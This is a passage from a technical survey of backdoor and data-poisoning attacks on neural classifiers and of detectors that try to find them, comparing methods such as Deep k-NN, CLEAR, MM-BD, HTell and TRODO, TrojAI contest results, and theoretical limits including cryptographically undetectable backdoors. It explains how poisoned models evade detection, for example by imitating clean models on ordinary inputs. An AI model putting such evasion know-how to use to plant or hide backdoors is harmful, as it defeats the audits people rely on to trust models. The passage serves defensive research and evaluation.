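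The attack by Turner and colleagues needs far less poisoned data than that. With a faint trigger and ordinary data augmentation, it required about 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. A low success rate for the faint trigger doesn't mean the model is safe, because whenever that trigger worked on more than 20% of test images, a fully visible version of the same pattern worked on nearly all of them. Detection rates above 90% at heavy poisoning therefore don't show that a defender would catch a lightly poisoned model with an effective backdoor.

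### Poisoning aimed at a single input

An attacker may want a model to misclassify only one particular image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) that correctly labelled training images can cause such an error without degrading the classifier's overall performance. In their experiments, one poisoned image was enough when the victim adapted an existing network through transfer learning, but about 50 were needed when the victim trained the whole network.

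*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta et al., 2019) illustrates the mechanism with a photograph of an airplane that the attacker wants the model to classify as a frog. The poisoned images look like frogs and are labeled "frog", but their features are close to those of the airplane. As the network learns to classify them as frogs, its decision boundary moves to enclose both them and the airplane. The network still classifies other airplanes correctly, and the attacker doesn't have to change the photograph when the model is in use.

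Researchers disagree about whether triggerless poisoning counts as a backdoor attack. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) treats the two as separate, while other papers call triggerless poisoning a sample-targeted backdoor. Unlike with a trigger-based backdoor, a defender has no shared pattern to reconstruct.

### Filtering by nearest neighbours

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned images by their position in feature space. Deep k-NN, a filter by Peri and colleagues, finds each training example's k nearest neighbours in that space and removes the example if its label isn't the most common one among them.

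Suppose five poisoned "frogs" lie among hundreds of airplanes. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image could all be other poisoned images, so the filter would keep it. With k = 11, at most four neighbours can be poisoned, and the other seven are probably airplanes, so the filter removes it. The defender doesn't need to know the number of poisoned images as long as k is more than about twice that number.

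Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against two attacks, counting only sets of poisoned images that had worked on an undefended network. The filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones in tests of feature collision, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues. It removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones in tests of convex polytope, which surrounds the chosen image with poisoned ones. Neither attack succeeded after filtering. A simpler filter, which removes the examples farthest from their class average, caught 509 of the convex polytope images but only 395 of the feature collision ones.

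The choice of k matters more when classes differ in size. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. If k is too small, a tight cluster of poisoned images can outvote the images around it, and if k is too large, the filter removes many clean images. Protection weakened when the chosen image's true class had less than about 70% as many examples as the others, because too few examples of that class surrounded the poisoned images. Duplicating the smaller class's examples restored nearly perfect protection.

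Deep k-NN depends on features that already group images by class. In both experiments, Peri and colleagues trained the network on clean data before adding the poisoned images. This suits a user who is adapting a trusted model, but a user who trains from scratch on suspect data has no such network. The filter also works on the assumption that poisoned images lie among examples of another class, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less effective when they don't. They didn't test it on backdoors with triggers.

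### Pockets in the decision boundary

A user who downloads a finished model can't filter its training data. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (*CLEAR*, ICCV 2021) look for traces of sample-targeted poisoning in the model itself. They argue that the image the attacker wants misclassified usually stays among the other images of its true class in feature space, so the network has to bend its boundary around that one point, creating a small pocket of the wrong class. In their illustration, a small network trained on the Swiss roll, a standard set of points arranged in a spiral, had a smooth boundary when clean and a pocket around the targeted point when poisoned.

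CLEAR searches for points of one class that surround a point of another. For each pair of a source class s and a possible target t, it takes the features of five clean images of class s as starting points, called anchors. It then moves the anchors a_1 to a_5 to minimise

(1/5) Σ L(a_i, s) + L(c, t) + (α/5) Σ ‖a_i − c‖²

Here c is the average of the anchors, L(a, s) is the classification loss for label s at point a, and α is the weight of the last term. The first term keeps the anchors in class s, the second pushes their average into class t, and the third keeps the anchors close together. The search succeeds if the model assigns all five anchors to s and their average to t. For example, if class t covers only the interval from 0.48 to 0.52 on a line, anchors at 0.45 and 0.55 are outside it but their average is inside.

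The search has to use a layer that is followed by some non-linear processing. A linear head has flat boundaries, so the average of several points in one class always lies in that class, and no pocket can exist in the head's input features. When a network ends in a single linear layer, Zhu and colleagues therefore search the features before its last convolutional block.

Geometry also explains why broad sampling would rarely find a pocket. Suppose a defender draws random probes from a ball of radius R in a 512-dimensional feature space, and the ball contains a pocket of radius 0.9R, which is unrealistically large. Each probe's chance of landing in the pocket is 0.9⁵¹², or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Similarly, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random plane through an image at distance R from a pocket's centre typically passes about 0.9997R from that centre, hardly closer than the image itself.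 Planes through three photographs aren't completely random, but even if one crossed a pocket, the pocket would probably cover too little of the map to change any label's share noticeably.

CLEAR repeats its search fewer than ten times for each pair of classes and flags the model if more than half of the searches succeed. To repair the model, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune it on a small set of clean images and the points found inside pockets, which they label with the class of the surrounding anchors. The table shows the share of poisoned models that CLEAR detected and the share that still misclassified the chosen image after repair. Label flipping gives that image the wrong label in the training data, while the other attacks use correctly labelled images placed near it in feature space.

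| Attack | Detected, last layer retrained | Still fooled | Detected, whole network retrained | Still fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Convex polytope, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 3.8% | 95.7% | 7.1% |
| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 5.0% | 95.7% | 8.6% |
| Bullseye polytope, many views of one car | 93.8% | 8.8% | 87.1% | 15.7% |
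| Label flipping, ten ImageNet classes | 95% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Bullseye polytope, ten ImageNet classes | 95% | 5% | 80% | 20% |

Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two other trigger-based detectors found none of these models. Repair changed clean accuracy by about one percentage point. When the attacker had retrained the whole network on label-flipped CIFAR-10 data, fine-tuning on clean images alone repaired none of the models, while adding the pocket points repaired 60%.

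The main gap in the evidence is the false positive rate, because the detection tables cover only poisoned models. A clean network can also have curved boundaries, and any inward bend allows several points of one class to surround a point of another. The size penalty favours tight pockets, but only tests on clean models could show whether it excludes ordinary bends. Zhu and colleagues note that repairing a clean model by mistake should do little harm, but a false positive would still matter to a user who needs to know whether to trust the model's supplier.

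They also argue that an attacker can't avoid creating a pocket without causing conspicuous errors on normal images, but their own results weaken this argument. Detection rates fell when the whole network was retrained, and they suggest this is because the chosen image's features may have moved out of its original class. Yet all the poisoned models lost less than 5 percentage points of clean accuracy, so an image's features can apparently move without causing conspicuous errors.

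A single search takes less than a second. Ten searches for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in a ten-class model would take up to 15 minutes. A model with 200 classes has 39,800 pairs, so searching them all ten times could take more than four days.

### Triggers that occur naturally

A semantic backdoor responds to the content of a scene. Abbasi and colleagues define semantic triggers as natural attributes or accessories, such as glasses. Other examples include green cars and cars parked in front of a striped wall. A defender can't recover such a trigger as one fixed patch, because every green car looks different.

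*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader version in which the attacker adds a whole category of unrelated images to one class. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles might label fruit and vegetables "horse". The experiments therefore don't directly test a trigger like green paint on an otherwise ordinary car.

In their scenario, the defender is a consumer protection authority that wants to check a company offering to train models for customers. The authority poses as a customer, supplies a dataset and a training recipe, and examines the model it gets back. It trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models and measures how far the company's model is from the clean ones. It can't just train the same model and compare the weights, because differences in hardware and random settings make exact reproduction impractical.

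To compare two models on an input, Berta and colleagues calculate the cosine distance between their lists of logits z and z':

1 − (z · z') / (‖z‖ ‖z'‖)

Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) have a distance of 0 because one is a multiple of the other, while logits of (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) have a distance of 0.53. The distance between the two models is the standard deviation of these distances over a set of inputs, so sharp disagreement on a few inputs has a large effect. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models.

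The inputs can be ordinary test images or images generated to reveal the backdoor. To generate an image, the method searches for features that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but that differ from a genuine example's, then creates an image with those features. Yang and colleagues' penalty similarly discounts a class's ordinary features. For one model with fruit and vegetables hidden in the "horse" class, the images generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

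The table shows the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Every poisoned model had one backdoored class, and the poisoned models in the authority's pool used other hidden categories. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
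|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model distance, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Model distance, generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff, another distance measure | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP, best version | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm, trigger inversion | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A score of 0.86 means the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly. With so few models, even a perfect score is compatible with a true value as low as 0.80. Berta and colleagues recommend asking the company to use adversarial training, which made poisoned models easier to distinguish here. The method also scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 models with a backdoor in every class, because it doesn't look for one class that stands out.

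Results were less consistent on other datasets. On dog breeds, the score was 0.43 with test images and 0.79 with adversarially altered ones. On faces, it was 0.50 with test images, 0.07 with generated images and 0.71 with training images, the best result. An authority can compare these kinds of images on its own pool before testing a company, but the best of several scores is likely to be somewhat optimistic.

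A company that knows the method can train its poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary inputs. In a test of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, where 15 of the poisoned models did this, the average score with test images fell to 0.39. The score with generated images was higher, at 0.68, probably because they cover inputs on which the model wasn't trained to imitate a clean one. Increasing the authority's pool from 28 to 180 models raised the generated-image score only to 0.72.

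Berta and colleagues also found that many poisoned models tended to assign unrelated images from outside the task to the backdoored class, along with images from the hidden category. This resembles the enlarged target region of an ordinary backdoor. But clean models also assigned far more unfamiliar images to some classes than to others, so an uneven distribution alone doesn't reveal a backdoor.

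The method requires the clean training data, the exact training recipe and enough computing power to train a pool of models. Someone who downloads a model trained on private data therefore can't use the method. Berta and colleagues estimate that it takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although an authority can reuse the pool while the test remains secret. The authority is testing the company and never intends to use the model, so Wang and colleagues' objection that a defender with clean models doesn't need the suspect one doesn't apply. A high score doesn't prove that the company planted a backdoor, because the company could also get one if it saved money by training for less time than agreed.

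## What tests on the same models show

Detectors usually do well in their own developers' tests, but those tests use different models, attacks and thresholds, so they don't show which detector is best. Three papers report tests of several detectors on a common set of models, and two contests scored detectors on models hidden from the competitors. Activation clustering is missing from these comparisons because it needs the training data.

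### Label areas, margins and reconstructed triggers

Su and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and MNTD on the same 640 models as Model X-ray. MNTD is the detector that learns from reference models. The table shows the average AUROC over seven all-to-one attacks.

| Dataset and network | Entropy score | Area score | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.603 | 0.863 |
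| Traffic signs, MobileNet-V3-Large | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.743 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | 0.911 | 0.980 | 0.874 | 0.582 | 0.703 |
| ImageNet-10, ViT-B-16 | 0.879 | 0.944 | 0.872 | 0.527 | 0.207 |

Neural Cleanse had the highest average of the three other methods and almost equalled the entropy score on the vision transformer, ViT-B-16. MNTD was never much better than guessing. Su and colleagues think it fails to generalise from the attacks in its reference models to the attacks being tested.

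MM-BD nearly matched Model X-ray on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC on the vision transformer was 0.207, which means that in 79% of pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, it rated the clean one as more suspicious. The margins of clean and backdoored transformers differ in the opposite direction from what MM-BD assumes. A defender would have to test the score on labelled models before knowing to reverse it, and MM-BD is supposed to work without labelled models. Su and colleagues note that MM-BD does worse on larger networks but don't explain the reversal.

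Searching every class also takes longer as the number of classes grows. Neural Cleanse took 243 seconds per model on CIFAR-10 and 2,432 on CIFAR-100, while MM-BD took 75 and 830. Model X-ray took about 36 seconds on both.

Su and colleagues also varied the backdoor's source and target classes. They used BadNets patches on CIFAR-10, with ten backdoored models for each mapping. In the table, "2 to 1" means the trigger sends two classes to one target, and "10 to 10" is an all-to-all backdoor.

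| Mapping | Entropy score | Area score | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.525 | 1.000 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.419 | 0.571 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.824 | 0.967 | 0.784 | 0.503 | 0.006 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.829 | 0.862 | 0.826 | 0.487 | 0.081 |
| 3 to 3 | 0.839 | 0.821 | 0.423 | 0.535 | 0.007 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.638 | 0.862 | 0.284 | 0.518 | 0.448 |
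| 10 to 10 | 0.423 | 0.746 | 0.439 | 0.466 | 0.671 |

The entropy score detects a backdoor when one label dominates the map. When several target regions grow, they split the map, and with ten targets the score is no better than guessing. The area score is less affected because the labels of the three clean images still cover less of the map, whichever labels replace them. With so few models, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the small differences in the table mean little.

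MM-BD's results for backdoors with few source classes are hard to reconcile with its original paper, in which Wang and colleagues detected 77% to 90% of CIFAR-10 backdoors with a single source class. An AUROC of 0.006 means that MM-BD almost always rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Chance can't explain this, so either the margins in these models differ systematically from those in the original tests or the scoring contained an error.

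### Eight detectors with fixed thresholds

Yu and colleagues compared HTell with seven other methods on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. Among the seven, DF-TND tests how easily small changes push inputs into each class, and FreeEagle searches for internal features that favour each class. The last column shows how often each detector would be right if half of the models were clean, calculated from its two error rates.

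| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average time per model | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47.2% | 15.1% | over 24 hours on TinyImageNet | 66% |
| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.6% | 3.3 hours | 66% |
| DF-TND | 7.3% | 9.1% | 2.5 hours | 49% |
| DQ | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.22 milliseconds | 71% |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes | 61% |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes | 58% |
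| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours | 64% |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds | 99% |

BARBIE's high true positive rate is misleading because it also flagged more than half of the clean models. On an equal mix of clean and backdoored models, it would be slightly less accurate than Neural Cleanse. BARBIE also had an easier task, since the other detectors had to name the right target class as well as flag the backdoored model. The second-best method was DQ, which only checks the average weights in the last layer.

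The total for Neural Cleanse doesn't match its results on the four datasets. Those results average about 56% when weighted by the number of models, which would raise its accuracy on an equal mix to 70%.

The comparison gave HTell some advantages. Yu and colleagues chose its thresholds to keep the false positive rate below 5%. They retuned the other detectors for each dataset and architecture, using over a thousand extra models, but they don't say whether the same limit applied, and each of these detectors flagged at least 9% of clean models. To save time on traffic signs and TinyImageNet, they ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DF-TND only on the suspected target class. Neural Cleanse normally compares all the classes, so this wasn't quite the published method. Even so, better calibration alone is unlikely to close a gap of nearly 30 percentage points.

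In a harder test, Yu and colleagues used two attacks, one that spreads the trigger over separate patches and one that gives different groups of images different triggers. HTell detected 87 of 88 backdoored models and flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. BARBIE also detected 87 but flagged 41 clean models. MM-BD detected only 5 backdoored models.

### Adversarial training and all-to-all backdoors

Mirzaei and colleagues compared TRODO with other detectors on ordinary and adversarially trained models. The table shows the share of ResNet-18 models that each method classified correctly, averaged over five datasets. UMD is a detector designed for backdoors with several source and target classes.

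| Detector | All-to-one, ordinary | All-to-one, adversarial | All-to-all, ordinary | All-to-all, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 17.7% |
| MNTD | 58.1% | 51.7% | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 47.7% |
| UMD | 75.4% | 58.0% | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| FreeEagle | 76.3% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| TRODO without clean images | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
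| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.1% |

The figures here for Neural Cleanse and MNTD on adversarially trained all-to-one models are averages of the per-dataset results. The averages printed in the paper are 2 to 3 points higher.

Adversarial training lowered the scores of MM-BD and UMD by about 17 points each on all-to-one backdoors, but lowered FreeEagle's by only four. This may be because adversarial training directly limits the effect of pixel changes, and MM-BD searches over pixels while FreeEagle searches the network's internal features. Mirzaei and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

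The all-to-all results for Neural Cleanse and MNTD are suspiciously low. Half of the models were clean, so a detector that called every model clean would score 50%. To score 23.1%, Neural Cleanse must have flagged at least 54% of the clean models, even if it missed every backdoor. Yu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% for the same method. Neural Cleanse can miss all-to-all backdoors, but that can't explain false alarms on clean models, so the settings or thresholds probably contributed to the poor result.

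### Why the rankings change

MM-BD is an example of how much the results depend on who runs the test. It would be right about 90% of the time on an equal mix of clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models, based on the error rates in its own paper. Mirzaei and colleagues measured 77%, and the rates that Yu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 correspond to 53%.

The network's architecture accounts for some of this variation. Yu and colleagues planted the same eight patch triggers in CIFAR-10 models of five architectures, with 32 backdoored models per architecture. MM-BD detected 88% of the backdoored EfficientNet models but only 6% of the GoogLeNet ones, and it also flagged half of the clean GoogLeNet models. The dataset matters too. On traffic signs, MM-BD's detection rate fell to 43% for EfficientNet but rose from 47% to 95% for PreActResNet-18. Su and colleagues tested only one architecture per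 dataset in their main experiment, so its results can't separate the two effects.

BARBIE has a similar weakness. In a test with several poisoning rates, it detected 44 of 48 backdoored ResNet-18 models but only 13 of 48 ResNet-50 models. Yu and colleagues used a fixed number of search steps and suggest that larger networks may need more.

Detectors also tend to do better on the kind of models they were developed for. K-Arm, which comes from a team in TrojAI, was 26 points behind TRODO on ordinary all-to-one backdoors in the benchmark that Mirzaei and colleagues built. When they ran both detectors on five rounds of TrojAI's own image classifiers, K-Arm was more accurate in three, and it scored 91.3% to TRODO's 86.2% in the earliest.

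### Contests with hidden test models

TrojAI avoided some of these problems by keeping its test models secret. Teams received labelled training models for each round, then submitted software that the organisers ran on the secret models. In their final report on the programme, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew larger. Detectors that analyse the weights were faster and worked best on small models with a good reference set, but the traces of a backdoor became hard to find in large networks.

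Inversion methods from Purdue University reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four rounds on image classifiers. In three of those rounds, another team's inversion methods scored 0.61 to 0.71, so the choice of family matters less than how well a team implements it. The chapter on inversion also covers some detectors that don't reconstruct a trigger, such as one that measures how sensitive a game-playing agent's decisions are to its observations. The successes that the chapter reports outside image classification are therefore weaker evidence for inversion itself.

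The organisers checked whether detectors had specialised too narrowly by running submissions from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors from that round worked on the earlier models, but none worked well on the later ones. By the next round, the same team had detectors that did well on two rounds and reasonably on the third.

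Some detectors also overfitted the training models of their own round. Three early submissions from one team were very accurate on the training models but poor on the hidden ones. Detectors were no more accurate on the test models than on a second hidden set, so the teams hadn't gained an advantage by submitting repeatedly and learning from their scores.

Moving between domains was even harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques developed for images often fail on language models and need substantial work to adapt. Within a round, detectors worked fairly well across different architectures but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. But the teams had labelled examples from each round, so these results don't show how well a detector works on an architecture for which it has no labelled examples.

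For the December 2020 round, the organisers combined 17 detectors from three teams by training a classifier on their outputs. Its cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.148, about 0.08 lower than with the best single team's detectors. Always answering "50%" would give a loss of 0.69. Five selected detectors did almost as well as all 17, which suggests that the teams' methods made different mistakes.

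The Rayan AI Contest also used hidden models. *No Trust Issues Here* describes the backdoor detector from the team that won the contest overall across three tasks. The detector came second, with 78% accuracy, while the tenth-placed detector reached 65%. It builds on MM-BD, which starts from random pixels and scored about 60%. The new version starts from the activations of clean images in an early layer and changes them to maximise each class's confidence. It then checks whether the highest confidence is an outlier. The team chose the layer after trying all of them on PreActResNet-18, so the method might need retuning for other networks.

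### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Most benchmarks include only backdoors that work almost every time. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a less reliable backdoor, which might leave a fainter trace. The TrojAI organisers tested this on language models they had excluded from two rounds because the triggers were too unreliable.

The models in the first group answered questions about a text. Their F1 scores, which measure how accurately they gave the attacker's answers, were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas the original round had required at least 0.75. Detectors did almost as well on these models as on the original ones, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

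The second group was larger models that generate text. Four detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on the original test models, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and it is unclear why the two rounds differ. The organisers didn't run this test on image classifiers, so these results don't show whether an unreliable trigger would enlarge a decision region enough to be noticed.

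### Natural trojans and false alarms

A clean model can learn a shortcut that an attacker could exploit. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has seen many schools with football pitches but few military bases with one. If it relies on the pitch, someone could disguise a base as a school by building one. For a given class y, they measure such a weakness by the increase in errors when a feature is present:

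effect = P(error | feature present, class y) − P(error | feature absent, class y)

If the model misclassifies 45% of bases with a pitch and 5% of those without one, the effect is 40 percentage points. The formula assumes the feature is independent of the class and of other features. In this example it isn't, because pitches are more common at schools.

An alarm about such a model is false if the user wants to know whether the supplier tampered with it, but may be correct if the user wants to know whether an attacker could control its output. Benchmarks count these alarms as false, so a detector scores worse for finding a real weakness that nobody planted.

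To look for natural trojans, the organisers picked clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. Some of this overlap could be chance. If four detectors each independently flagged 10% of clean models, about 5% of clean models would be flagged by at least two detectors.

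The misjudged models had some features in common. In one image round, they tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In a round on language models that judge whether a review is positive, half of the misjudged models were trained on a single dataset of grocery reviews, out of 11 in use. The evidence on adversarial training is mixed, though. Ex-Ray, which presents a filter for natural triggers, says that these triggers are common in models that haven't had adversarial training, citing the second TrojAI round as an example. Yet only 2 of the 72 clean models in that round were misjudged by half of the teams.

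The organisers also computed patches for the traffic-sign classifiers in round 11 to see whether natural weaknesses could match planted triggers. Some of the patches computed on backdoored models recovered the planted backdoor. The remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. No patch of the same size and position as a real trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The organisers conclude that natural weaknesses are milder than planted backdoors and didn't appear to distort the contest's scores.

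That conclusion may not apply to other rounds. In round 11, only 1 of 108 clean models was wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams, so there were hardly any shared false alarms that natural weaknesses could explain. A test on round 5, where 36 of 252 clean models were flagged that widely, would have been more informative, although those were language models and the test would have had to use words instead of patches.

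### Results under difficult conditions

The table shows results for each family of detectors under conditions that tend to cause failures. The figures come from different studies and use different measures, so they are not comparable across a row. "Untested" means the studies compared here give no result for that combination.

| Condition | Label areas | Margins and random probes | Paths across the boundary | Trigger inversion | Activation clustering |
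|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many targets (all-to-all) | Area score: AUROC 0.746; entropy score: 0.423 | HTell: 693 of 700 detected; MM-BD: 49% accuracy | TRODO: 87.5% accuracy; AEVA weakens from three targets | Neural Cleanse: AUROC 0.439; FeatureRE: 9 of 10 detected | Untested |
| Low poisoning rate | Both scores weaker at 1% | At 1%, HTell: 43 of 48 detected; MM-BD: 9 of 48 | TRODO: 88.8% accuracy at 1% | Untested | At 0.3%, all patch poison removed but no blended poison |
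| Dispersed trigger | Entropy score misses Blended | HTell: 87 of 88 detected; MM-BD: 5 of 88 | AEVA finds scattered pixels but misses large patches | For image filters, UNICORN: 97.5% accuracy; Neural Cleanse: 52.5% | No blended poison removed at 0.3% |
| Adversarial training (all-to-one) | Untested | MM-BD: accuracy falls from 79% to 62%; HTell untested | TRODO: accuracy falls from 91% to 87% | K-Arm: accuracy falls from 65% to 54% | Untested |
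| New architecture | Similar scores across several CIFAR-10 networks | MM-BD: AUROC 0.207 on a vision transformer; HTell untested without new calibration | TRODO untested without a new surrogate model | Neural Cleanse: AUROC 0.77 to 0.89 on four networks | Untested |

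## What theory says about the limits of detection

The failures described so far are specific to particular detectors, and a better detector might avoid them. Theorists have looked for failures that no detector can avoid and found three obstacles. There may be too little data to distinguish a poisoned training set from a clean one. A model may contain evidence of a backdoor that no feasible computation can extract. An attacker's trigger may also be identical to a natural feature of the data, so that no detector can tell the two apart.

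### Detection as a hypothesis test

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat every training example as a random draw. Clean examples come from a distribution P_0, and a backdoored training set also contains examples from a second distribution, P_b. A coin toss decides whether the model gets a clean or a backdoored training set, and the detector must determine which. Its error α is the probability of a wrong answer, so random guessing gives α = 0.5.

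They define four types of detector, each with more information than the one before:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | the trained model and some clean examples |
| 1 | the training set and some clean examples |
| 2 | the training set and the exact distribution P_0 |
| 3 | the training set and both distributions, P_0 and P_b |

Someone who has downloaded a model is in the position of a Type 0 detector, which sees only the model. A detector with more information can always imitate one with less. A Type 1 detector can train a model on its data and run a Type 0 detector on it, and a Type 2 detector can draw all the clean examples that a Type 1 detector needs. So if no Type 2 detector can reach a certain error, no Type 0 detector can either.

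The main theorem concerns Type 2. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pichler and colleagues consider only attackers whose P_b is at least 1 − β away from P_0. A small β means that poisoned examples look very different from clean ones, which should help the defender. Even so, a detector whose error is at most α for every such pair of distributions needs a training set of size

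N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (β|X| − 1)L), with L = ln(1/(2α))

Here |X| is the alphabet size, the number of different examples that could occur. If |X| is one million, β is 0.1 and α is 0.05, then L is 2.30 and the detector needs at least 479 training examples.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean data are spread evenly over a million values, while the attacker poisons the whole training set, drawing only from a secret, randomly chosen 100,000 of them. A Type 3 detector knows the secret values, so it can check a single training example against them and be wrong only 5% of the time. A Type 2 detector doesn't know them, so it can't tell the attacker's examples from clean ones until some value appears twice, and repeats are rare until the number of examples approaches the square root of 100,000, about 316.

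The requirement is impossible to meet for images. Each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has 256 levels, so |X| is 256³⁰⁷². With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound exceeds 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is about 60. Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee detection. Pichler and colleagues prove that detection is possible with enough data, but in the case with a million values, their guarantee requires about 11 trillion examples.

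The theorem rules out a single detector that works for every distribution of clean data and every attacker. A detector for a narrower case, such as patches on photographs, remains possible, and Pichler and colleagues note that detection succeeds in specific settings. In their toy example, a detector examines data along only one direction. An attacker who knew that direction poisoned half of 150 examples without changing the statistics along it. The classifier's decision boundary moved, but the detector did not flag the change (p = 0.24). Their definition also covers more than backdoors, because P_b can be any sufficiently different distribution, even one that doesn't teach the model a trigger.

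Narrowing the range of possible distributions can help detection. If it is possible to learn from clean examples alone how to recognise data from outside the clean distribution, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as a Type 3 detector. This result doesn't extend to Type 0, where the defender has only the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The statistical limit applies even to a defender with unlimited computing power. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead consider a defender with realistic computing power and an attacker who trains the model. The attacker uses one algorithm to produce a model and a secret key, and a second algorithm that uses the key to change any input slightly so that its label switches.

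Such a backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) |

is negligible. These probabilities are the true and false positive rates, so a test that caught 90% of the backdoored models would also flag about 90% of clean ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. A black-box test can only query the model, while a white-box test also sees the weights.

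Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to a model trained by any method. They assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the secret key can produce. On every input without a valid signature, the backdoored model gives the same answer as the original.

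This construction defeats any detector that samples decision regions. Model X-ray's 200,000 grid queries are an efficient test, as would be 200 million queries on more carefully chosen planes. In a simpler version of the construction, a given input activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 128, the chance that any of 200,000 queries activates it is at most 6 × 10⁻³⁴. The backdoored model's maps would therefore almost certainly be identical to the original model's, as would every score computed from them.

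These models have a short path across the boundary, because the trigger changes only a limited number of input values. But even with the weights, no efficient search can find an input on which the two models differ, so trigger inversion can't recover the planted trigger. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures, so the guarantee that the two models can't be told apart covers only black-box tests.

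Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for a much smaller class of models, which have one hidden layer with fixed random weights and a trained output layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under the assumptions in the table, no efficient test can identify the backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data. This includes tests based on activation clustering, random probes or any statistic of the weights.

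| Result | Models | Tests that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | any training method | black-box | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | one hidden layer of random cosine features | white-box | certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | one hidden layer of random ReLU features | white-box | finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |
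| Kalavasis and colleagues | any training method, followed by obfuscation | white-box | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

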